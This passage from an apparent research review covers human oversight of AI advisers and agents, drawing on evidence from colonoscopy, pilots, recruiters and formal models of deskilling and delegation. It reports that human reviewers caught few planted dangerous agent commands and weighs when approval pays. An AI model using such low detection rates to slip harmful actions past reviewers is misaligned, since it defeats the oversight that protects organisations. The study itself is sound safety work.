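Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies. Most of the experimental evidence on them comes from medicine, airport security and laboratory tasks, not from people approving an agent's actions.

Reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's, which is meant to prevent anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to over-rely on an AI. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The method also suits a diagnosis better than a stream of commands, because a programmer can't write down an expectation hundreds of times a day. Before reading an agent's plan, however, the programmer could list the systems the agent should need to access.

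In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. The evidence that this helps people catch dangerous actions is indirect. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without checking, but they may be more careful people. More than half of the developers found large changes difficult to review, so batches have to stay small. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task, not only at the end, but this does not show that they caught more errors. Batch review protects against irreversible actions only if the agent works on a copy until someone approves the changes.

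Breaks and rotation have less support than their popularity suggests. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* notes that breaks are known to counter the decline in attention during long monitoring tasks. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts reading the mammograms of more than a million women and found no drop in cancer detection across 200 women read in a row. The share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the end. In an airport study it cites, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes caught as many planted threats as those who worked for 20. The mammogram readers set their own pace, and the screeners on longer sessions could choose when to rest. A programmer whose agent interrupts with a question every few minutes has no such control,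 so letting reviewers set the pace may matter more than scheduling breaks.

Planted errors have the best experimental support. Many countries require airports to project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a rare letter among similar ones. Extra trials that always contained the letter helped them find it in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In an experiment with two rare letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% when both were planted. But when only one was planted, people got no better at finding the other. The paper also reviews remedies that failed in earlier studies, including a forced delay before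 people could answer. This suggests that merely making users wait before they can click "approve" may not help.

The benefit may also fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers whose previous task had ended in a visible failure caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the result suggests that reminders have to be frequent. Detection also rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the increase.

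An organisation can also plant errors to measure a detection rate it would otherwise have to guess. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such tests for people who take advice from AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) adds that testers should count false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the results to grade employees.

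The furniture maker could add one invoice with a false bank account to the clerk's queue each week, with a safeguard that stops the payment if the clerk approves it. If the clerk caught 40 of 50 in a year, the true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. To learn how well the clerk spots inflated prices, the managers would need to plant invoices with inflated prices too.

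## Do people lose skills when an AI advises them or acts for them?

The furniture maker's clerk has to know roughly what timber costs in order to spot an inflated price on an invoice. Clerks learn this by handling invoices, so a clerk who has only pressed an approval button for three years may no longer know it. Skills generally decay when people stop using them, according to research that Gan and Gan summarise. How much AI adds to the problem is less certain. Few studies have tested people without AI after they had worked with it, and the results of the two most direct ones seem to conflict.

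### A backup without practice

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant because a machine can run it better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to take over when the machine fails. By then the operator is out of practice, because the machine has been doing all the routine work. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

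Bainbridge thought that both manual and mental skills would fade. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge fades because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

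The argument also applies to advice. Bainbridge noted that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. But Bainbridge was arguing from earlier research on operators, and the paper doesn't measure how much skill people lose by taking advice, or how quickly.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

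The best evidence on this question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. An AI program can analyze the video and draw boxes around possible polyps. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate doesn't measure the share of all adenomas that the doctor finds, because the number missed is unknown.

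Four Polish centres installed such a program in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

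Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the busier doctors may have been rushed or tired. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways. Zhou also points out that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for polyps.

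The results from the days with AI are also puzzling. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, a lower rate than before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect an increase. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The data fit two explanations. The Polish doctors may have become so much less careful that the AI could not make up for it, or something unrelated to AI, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered detection on all days.

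Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search less thoroughly on a day without it. The patient examined that day is no better off than if the doctor had lost skill, though the habit might be easier to reverse.

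*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation but depends on the doctor's estimate of size. Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had it.

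| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues: experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a success | Any adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) | 27.2% (AI removed) | 36.3% (AI removed) |

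This is fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill among the experienced doctors. A drop proportional to the Polish one would have lowered their rate to about 22%, just below the confidence interval of roughly 23% to 31%. But they had found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have mostly ignored it and had little opportunity to become dependent on it. The 5 mm threshold could also hide a loss, because AI mainly helps doctors find smaller polyps, which are the ones they might stop looking for.

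The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, after at least 91 each in the first. These three had also found the fewest polyps at the start, so the group's average rose partly because they contributed so little to it later. The other four doctors' detection rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The three's rate fell from 24.7% to 17.9%, but their 56 late procedures are too few to show whether they got worse. The last phase also came about two years after the group's first procedures in the study, and ordinary practice in that time could have offset some loss of skill.

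Both studies could be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. But they averaged results over many procedures in the last phase, so a short dip in performance at the start might not show. Such a dip would matter to a hospital whose AI fails for a day. A firmer answer would need a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all unaided at intervals.

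### Advice and the work that remains

In both studies the AI only advised. It drew boxes, while the doctor steered the camera and decided what to remove. So if AI did cause the Polish drop, letting doctors make the decisions was not enough to protect their ability to work alone.

When an AI only advises, the person still makes the decisions, but whether they keep their skills depends on which parts of the work they still do. In colonoscopy, the skill at risk is visual search, and the AI shares that search even though it makes no decisions. Similarly, if the furniture maker's assistant reports that an invoice matches the order and the clerk then types in the payment, the clerk practises entering payments but not checking invoices. An approval role usually gives even less practice, because the assistant fills in the payment as well.

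An organisation can help people keep more of their practice by showing them the AI's advice only after they have given their own answer. A radiologist who records a reading before seeing the AI's still does the whole search. Answering first did not make clinicians more accurate in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but it could be worthwhile for the practice alone.

### Manual and mental skills in pilots

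Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they offer some evidence on which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With all the automation off, the crew had to hold a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

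Other researchers also found weaknesses in manual flying. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance fell below the standard required to earn an airline transport pilot's certificate, so some of them had probably got worse since earning it. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted these pilots' performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. They also cite simulator tests from 2010 in which Ebbatson and colleagues linked manual handling to recent experience.

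These results are correlations, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both do it more often and be better at it. Still, they suggest that a long career does little to protect a pilot's skills if the practice was years ago. They may also conflict less with Casner's results than they appear to, because long-haul crews make only a few flights a month and so get little manual practice even when they land manually. A manual approach also takes some thought, so a poor one may not be purely a failure of manual skill.

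The research Gan and Gan summarise also found that skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones. This is a bad sign for people with AI advisers, which mostly take over cognitive work. Casner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such skills can fade within four months. They also suggest that pilots may keep them by actively following the flight while the automation flies. A programmer who predicts what an agent's change should look like before reading it might benefit in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this over months.

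### Skills that people never gain

Bainbridge was also concerned about later operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and the plants depended on that experience, which later operators could not be expected to have. An experienced worker who has lost a skill may need only a refresher, but someone who never had it must learn it from scratch, perhaps when nobody is left to teach it.

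A manager can easily overlook this, because beginners may perform very well while using the AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of their procedures with AI, but there was no clear sign afterwards that they had learned anything from it. A supervisor would have to test trainees without the AI to find out what they have learned.

AI can help people learn, though. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six new doctors at one Polish centre, three trained with AI and three without. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have searched for about a minute longer, although search times were missing from many records. Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's frequent alerts,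 including the false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the intestine more thoroughly.

The comparison involves 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their groups. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which detection rates among gastroenterology trainees range from 14% to 36%. With such variation, one unusually good trainee could account for much of a five-point difference. The study gives no sign that training with AI harmed these doctors, but it is weak evidence that it helped them.

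The effect on skills probably depends on how people use the AI. Gan and Gan mention an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect varied with how they used it. Because the experiment was about gaining a skill, it doesn't show how quickly an experienced programmer would lose one. A trainee practises judgment when they have to check every alert, but may only practise asking for answers if they paste in finished ones. Organisations that use AI for junior work should therefore decide which tasks beginners will do themselves, even if experienced staff no longer need to do them.

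### Practice floors

Some industries require people to keep practising. A practice floor is a rule that they must do a task themselves a minimum number of times in a set period. Gan and Gan describe two American examples:

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
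| Other requirements described | 40 hours of supervised work before returning after a shortfall; a yearly operating test; yearly practice of certain abnormal events | None |

A minimum practice requirement protects only the skills that people use in meeting it. Three landings give a pilot some practice at handling the aircraft, but not necessarily at keeping track of its position without a map, the kind of skill that faded in the pilots Casner studied. A reactor operator could spend all seven shifts monitoring a plant without needing to intervene. The yearly test and practice in handling abnormal events cover some of the skills those shifts don't use.

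Someone also has to check whether people practice. After an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flight, and that it was not in a good position to determine how often they flew by hand.

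An organisation that uses AI could avoid that mistake with little effort, since its software can record which cases people handled alone. The furniture maker might have the clerk match 30 of the month's 600 invoices before seeing the assistant's notes, then compare the clerk's matches with those notes. At four minutes an invoice, this would take two hours a month. The assistant would still check every invoice, so the company would lose no protection.

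Practice sacrifices more performance when people have to work entirely without the AI. Spadaccini and colleagues suggest regular training sessions with the AI off. Suppose a hospital does 2,000 colonoscopies a year, 100 of them without AI for practice. Based on the averages from the 44 trials, doctors would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients. Even if this practice prevented a six-percentage-point drop in unaided detection, AI outages would have to affect about 133 procedures a year, or one in 15, before the practice made up for those 8 patients.

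The calculation changes if weaker skills also lower detection while the AI is on. If the detection rate fell by one percentage point over the other 1,900 procedures, doctors would find adenomas in 19 fewer patients, more than twice the number missed because of the practice. The hospital would therefore need to track its doctors' results with and without AI.

People may be able to practise without giving up the AI's help. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors did not see the AI's output but a second observer did. The same arrangement could let a doctor search unaided while someone else watched the AI's output for missed polyps, though this would require an extra person in the room. Simulators avoid the risk to patients. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so simulator training should teach general ways of solving problems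 as well as set responses.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Practice takes time and money, and some skills are not worth maintaining. If the AI finds more adenomas than a doctor alone and is always available, patients may lose little when doctors get worse at working without it. Spadaccini and colleagues reject the suggestion of simply leaving the AI on, on the grounds that it is meant to support doctors, not replace them. But the AI's intended purpose doesn't show that patients would be worse off if it were left on.

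A better reply is that the AI depends on some of the doctor's skills. It can mark only polyps that appear on the screen, so the doctor still has to clean the intestine and look behind its folds. If those skills declined, patients would be harmed even if the AI never failed. Losing the ability to notice a polyp already in view would matter less, because the AI can do that too.

Losing skills that are needed only in a failure matters much less if the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if this is simple and cheap. A hospital can likewise postpone a routine colonoscopy for a week, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. Bainbridge thought that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

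Postponing work is harder when many organisations lose the same AI at once. A hospital whose system breaks can send urgent patients elsewhere, unless every hospital nearby has lost the same program. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Catherine Menon raised the possibility of cyberattacks. The time needed to rebuild a skill also matters. A company can teach someone to enter payments in an afternoon, while a health service that stopped training doctors to read scans would need years to recover.

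People also need skill to judge an AI's work. If practised reviewers catch errors that the AI and any automated checks miss, keeping them in practice is worth paying for even if the system never goes down. If they catch almost none, as with the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, the money may be better spent on another safeguard. An organisation can test whether practice helps by planting errors and comparing reviewers who still do the work themselves with those who don't.

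Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A manager will find that spending hard to justify after three years without a failure, and formal models suggest that a better AI can weaken the incentive further. The furniture maker can limit the expense by choosing which skills to maintain. Its suppliers can probably wait two days for their money, so the clerk doesn't need to be able to match 600 invoices by hand at full speed. But someone should stay able to tell whether a letter about a new bank account is genuine, because a mistake could cost €8,400.

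## When does a formal model favour a weaker or less autonomous AI?

A formal model puts an argument into equations, so anyone can change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. Simple models favour less autonomy when a person's review prevents more loss than it causes. Some models also favour a weaker AI, one that is right less often than it could be, because people put in less effort or lose skill when the AI is good. The case for a weaker AI depends on much more specific assumptions than the case for less autonomy.

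### A break-even rule for approval

An organisation can decide whether a person should approve an agent's actions by comparing what review saves with what it costs. On average, approval pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the detection rate, and L is the loss from a harmful action. c is the cost of reviewing one action, including any delay, f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and V is the value lost each time that happens.

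Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands would do $50,000 of damage. These stakes are invented, but the 13.6% detection rate used here comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Having a programmer approve each command then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000 = $6.80 per command. At $90 an hour, ten seconds of the programmer's time costs $0.25. Wrongly blocking 1% of the good commands, at $5 each, adds about $0.05. Approval is therefore worth its total cost of about $0.30 per command, even though it misses most of the dangerous commands.

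Now suppose an automated check blocks 89% of the dangerous commands before the programmer sees them. People caught only about 5% of what the check missed, so their review saves about $0.28 per command, slightly less than the $0.30 it costs. Review saves less than it did without the check mainly because the check has already removed most of the danger.

More careful review might catch more dangerous commands, but it would also cost more. If the programmer spent two minutes on each command, the total cost would be about $3.05. Without the automated check, this review would pay for itself if the programmer caught just 6% of the dangerous commands. With the check, the programmer would have to catch 55% of the dangerous commands that remained.

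The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a harmful command would cost $5 million, even the quick review behind the check would save about $28 per command on average. A company that such a loss would bankrupt should give it more weight than this average does. The rule therefore favours requiring a person's approval for a few very serious actions. It can favour letting the AI take the rest directly, even when the person would sometimes catch an error.

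The rule oversimplifies by treating the detection rate as fixed. A better AI makes fewer harmful mistakes, so p falls, but people catch a smaller share of those mistakes when they are rare. People may also decide that checking carefully is no longer worth the effort.

### An AI that makes people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model this loss of effort. A company must choose one of several projects. The best project for the company is worth B to it and βb to an employee. The employee's favourite is worth b to the employee but only αB to the company. The other projects are bad enough that nobody would choose a project without knowing which one it was, and doing nothing is worth zero to both.

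The AI works out the value of every project with probability E. The employee does so with probability e, which depends on how hard they work. The AI prefers the project that is best for the company. Whoever has decision authority picks the project they prefer if they know the values, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If neither knows the values, the company does nothing.

To see how this works, let B and b be 1, α be 0.9 and β be 0.5, and let effort cost the employee e²/2. The employee works harder until a little more effort costs as much as it gains them. With this cost, that gives a simple answer in each case:

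- If the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI fails, so e = 1 − E.
- If the employee decides, their knowledge always matters, but the AI's choice is an acceptable backup worth half as much to them, so e = 1 − 0.5E.
- If there is no AI, e = 1, and the employee always learns the values.

The company's payoff is E + (1 − E) × e × 0.9 if the AI decides, and e × 0.9 + (1 − e) × E if the employee decides. An AI with E = 0.6 cuts the employee's effort, e, to 0.4 if the AI decides and to 0.7 if the employee decides.

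| Who decides | Company's payoff at E = 0.6 | Company's payoff at E = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.744 | 0.952 |
| Employee, with the AI's help | 0.81 | 0.924 |
| Employee, with no AI | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The AI with E = 0.6 makes the company worse off whoever decides. If the AI decides, it finds the company's best project 60% of the time. That project gives the company 0.1 more than the employee's favourite, so the average gain is 0.06. But in 24% of cases neither the AI nor the employee knows the values, and the company loses the 0.9 it would have had without the AI. That loss averages 0.216, far more than the gain.

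At E = 0.95 the employee makes almost no effort, but this hardly matters because there is little left for them to do. The company loses 0.043 from the just under 5% of cases where neither the AI nor the employee knows the values, but gains 0.095 from better choices. So an AI can be good enough that people stop trying but not good enough to replace them, and this problem disappears as the AI approaches perfection. With these numbers, using the AI is worse than having no AI when E is below 0.889 if the AI decides, and below 0.9 if the employee decides.

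The company should give the final choice to the employee when E is below 0.875 and to the AI when E is above that. The paper's shortcut for this comparison inverts the ratio between the two effort levels, so it would wrongly favour the AI even at E = 0.6.

In Athey and colleagues' model, a company might deliberately use an "unreliable" AI that fails more often than necessary, so that employees keep working. If employees have the final choice, the company might even use an "antagonistic" AI that recommends projects they dislike, which gives them a reason to find a better one themselves.

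Much of this depends on the employee being perfectly informed without the AI. Suppose instead the employee's favourite project is worth only 0.8 to them, so without the AI they learn the values 80% of the time. The company then gets 0.72 with no AI, but 0.768 if the employee decides with the AI's help at E = 0.6. In this case, an AI that helps the employee is worse for the company than no AI only if E is below 0.4.

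Using a weaker AI is also an indirect way to get more effort from the employee. If the company could make the employee investigate fully regardless of what the AI does, letting the original AI (E = 0.6) make the final choice would raise the company's payoff to 0.96. That is more than it would get with no AI, and slightly more than with the much stronger one. Before considering a weaker AI, a company should therefore look for other ways to keep people working, such as asking for their answer before showing them the AI's.

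### Recruiters and fact-checkers

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications, the recruiters judged 32 without feedback.

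| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is good evidence that a better AI can reduce effort. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and they followed its advice 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the other group. However, they did not click on significantly more of the information.

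The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is poor. The difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave recruiters more credit for being confident when right and less for being confident when wrong. The weaker AI's group scored higher, 7.37 against 7.16, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

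In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins points out that the 85%-accurate AI, deciding alone, would have beaten every group except the one with the perfect AI. Recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. They overruled even the perfect AI about 15% of the time, although their instructions said it was almost always right. For a company free to choose, these results favour giving the AI more authority over this task.

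Collins also notes that the instructions described the better of the two imperfect AIs as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins expects the findings on time and effort to hold up better than the finding on accuracy.

Dell'Acqua's own model has the same weakness as Athey and colleagues' model. It assumes that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly, so in the model a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, because people ignore it and do the work themselves. But the recruiters without an AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

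A larger experiment found the same loss of effort but not the paradox. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) showed 1,501 people an AI's estimates of the probability that statements were true, then asked them to judge the statements themselves. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. But more informative estimates still made them more accurate, because the information improved their accuracy more than the loss of effort reduced it. Hiding the AI's estimate or making it less precise would have made their decisions worse.

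Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used these results to predict how other arrangements would perform, then tested five of them on new participants. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured results. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was fairly confident and a person decided the rest. This arrangement had a predicted accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 67.3% for people without the AI's estimates.

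That AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers repeated the calculation with estimates from a mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement still left some statements to people but was negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The result is itself an estimate, because no new participants saw the newer model's estimates. It suggests that the accuracy gained by keeping people involved in a task can almost disappear within two years.

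### A better check and a weaker fallback

In the models of effort, people can work at full strength again as soon as the AI is gone, but lost skills take longer to return. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers look for errors using an automated check that is sometimes unavailable. The reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period, and the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. It knows that skills fade and bears the full loss from every missed error, so if its reviewers perform poorly without the check, that results from a deliberate choice.

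With the numbers they use, the detection rate is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the information from the check, which drops to zero when the check fails. The 0.25 is what people without special training can notice. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, and 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

Because of the square root, extra skill improves detection less when the check is more informative. For reviewers with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 53% to 64% with the least informative check (G = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the most informative one (G = 16). An organisation with a better check therefore has less reason to give its reviewers practice.

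| Check | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill | Detection while the check works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are for a check that fails after working for a long time. The difference shrinks quickly because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once and sees results in the next period. If new training took four periods to help and people lost 10% of their skill each period, they would need 37% more skill than the minimum when the failure began.

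On average, the model favours the stronger check. Over a long simulation that includes the failures, the organisation with the best check misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The organisation with the weakest check does better only during failures, when it misses 23.0% of errors compared with 41.3% for the one with the best. That matters if errors are more likely during failures, perhaps because a change in the system both disables the check and introduces faults. An attacker could also wait for a failure.

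A better response is to buy the best check and require a minimum level of skill. Starting from the same skill, the organisation's total cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest check and 0.701 with the best. Requiring enough skill for people to detect at least half of the errors during any failure raises the cost with the best check by 0.106, to 0.807, which is still less than half the cost with the weakest. The organisation could also tolerate more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training.

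Requiring a minimum matters more if other people suffer from the errors. In the model, if an organisation with the intermediate check bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it would detect 23% of errors when the check first failed, instead of 50%.

All these numbers are illustrative. The check is unavailable a fifth of the time and a typical failure lasts about eight periods, which would be remarkably bad for a commercial service. If failures were rarer, an organisation would probably have even less reason to choose to maintain skills. The model also assumes that skilled people add useful information while the check works. If they added it only during failures, improving the check would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

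### Reliance that feeds on itself

The organisation in Gan and Gan's model plans ahead, whereas in two models from March 2026 people simply delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Delegating gives them less practice, so their skill falls and the AI looks even better by comparison. Both models track a person's skill, H, and the share of tasks they delegate, D, each between 0 and 1. The AI's ability is A.

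In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) use these equations:

change in H = H(1 − H) × [(1 − D)(1 − H) − ΔDH]

change in D = κD(1 − D) × [(1 − H)² − (1 − A)²]

People gain skill from the tasks they still do and lose it, at a rate set by Δ, when they delegate. The parameter κ sets how fast they change their habits. The squared terms are the errors of the person and the AI, so delegation rises whenever the person's error is larger than the AI's.

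In the model, almost everyone ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything, depending on where they start. If Δ is 2 and both the person and the AI have an ability of 0.5, the person keeps their skill only if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks. If the AI's ability is 0.8, that threshold falls to a ninth or lower. A more capable AI therefore leads more people to lose their skill, and they may do better work for a long time before the loss shows.

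A practice floor could remove the tipping point by holding the share of delegated tasks, D, fixed. Skill then settles at a single level, (1 − D)/(1 − D + ΔD), but that level may be low. With Δ at 2, people who always do 20% of the tasks themselves keep a skill of only 0.11.

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han (2026), uses a similar equation for skill, but in this model people also delegate because others do. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when the AI's ability is 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. With an AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it raises their average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. This is the 92% improvement the paper reports, but it is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40% raises average skill to 0.528.

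In all the models, skill and reliance can tip in either direction, but only the simulations produce a sharp drop near one level of AI ability. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a better AI shifts the boundary between the two outcomes gradually. Even Park and colleagues' basic equations have no threshold at 0.85; it appears when they add random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary. They call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

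Neither model shows that a weaker AI would be better overall. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI and uses it will eventually perform worse than if they had never had it. But in their equations, anyone who keeps practising approaches perfection and so overtakes any imperfect AI. That may be reasonable for a student learning arithmetic, but not for work in which the AI is already better than any expert.

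Park and colleagues measure success by human skill alone. They find that if an AI with an ability of 0.90 is unavailable a quarter of the time, people's skill rises from 0.127 to 0.346. If people delegate everything they can and do the rest themselves, the average quality of the work would be about 0.76 with these interruptions and 0.90 without them. The interruptions are worthwhile only if the extra skill is valuable for another reason, such as catching the AI's errors or coping with a much longer outage.

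### Measured and chosen assumptions

Most of the numbers in these models are choices made to illustrate a mechanism.

| Model | Measured | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even rule | Detection rates | Chance of harm, size of loss, cost of review, wrong refusals |
| Athey and colleagues | None | Cost of effort, what each project is worth to each side, ability without AI |
| Gan and Gan | None | Speed of skill loss, cost of practice, frequency and length of failures |
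| Huang and Vishnoi | None | Speed of learning, forgetting and changes in reliance |
| Park and colleagues | Speed of forgetting in four fields | Social pressure, share of tasks the AI can do |

Even the measured forgetting rates are weakly supported. Park and colleagues fitted each one to a single observation, so almost any downward-sloping curve could have matched it. One of these observations is the drop in polyp detection at the Polish centres, which may not have been a loss of skill. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability.

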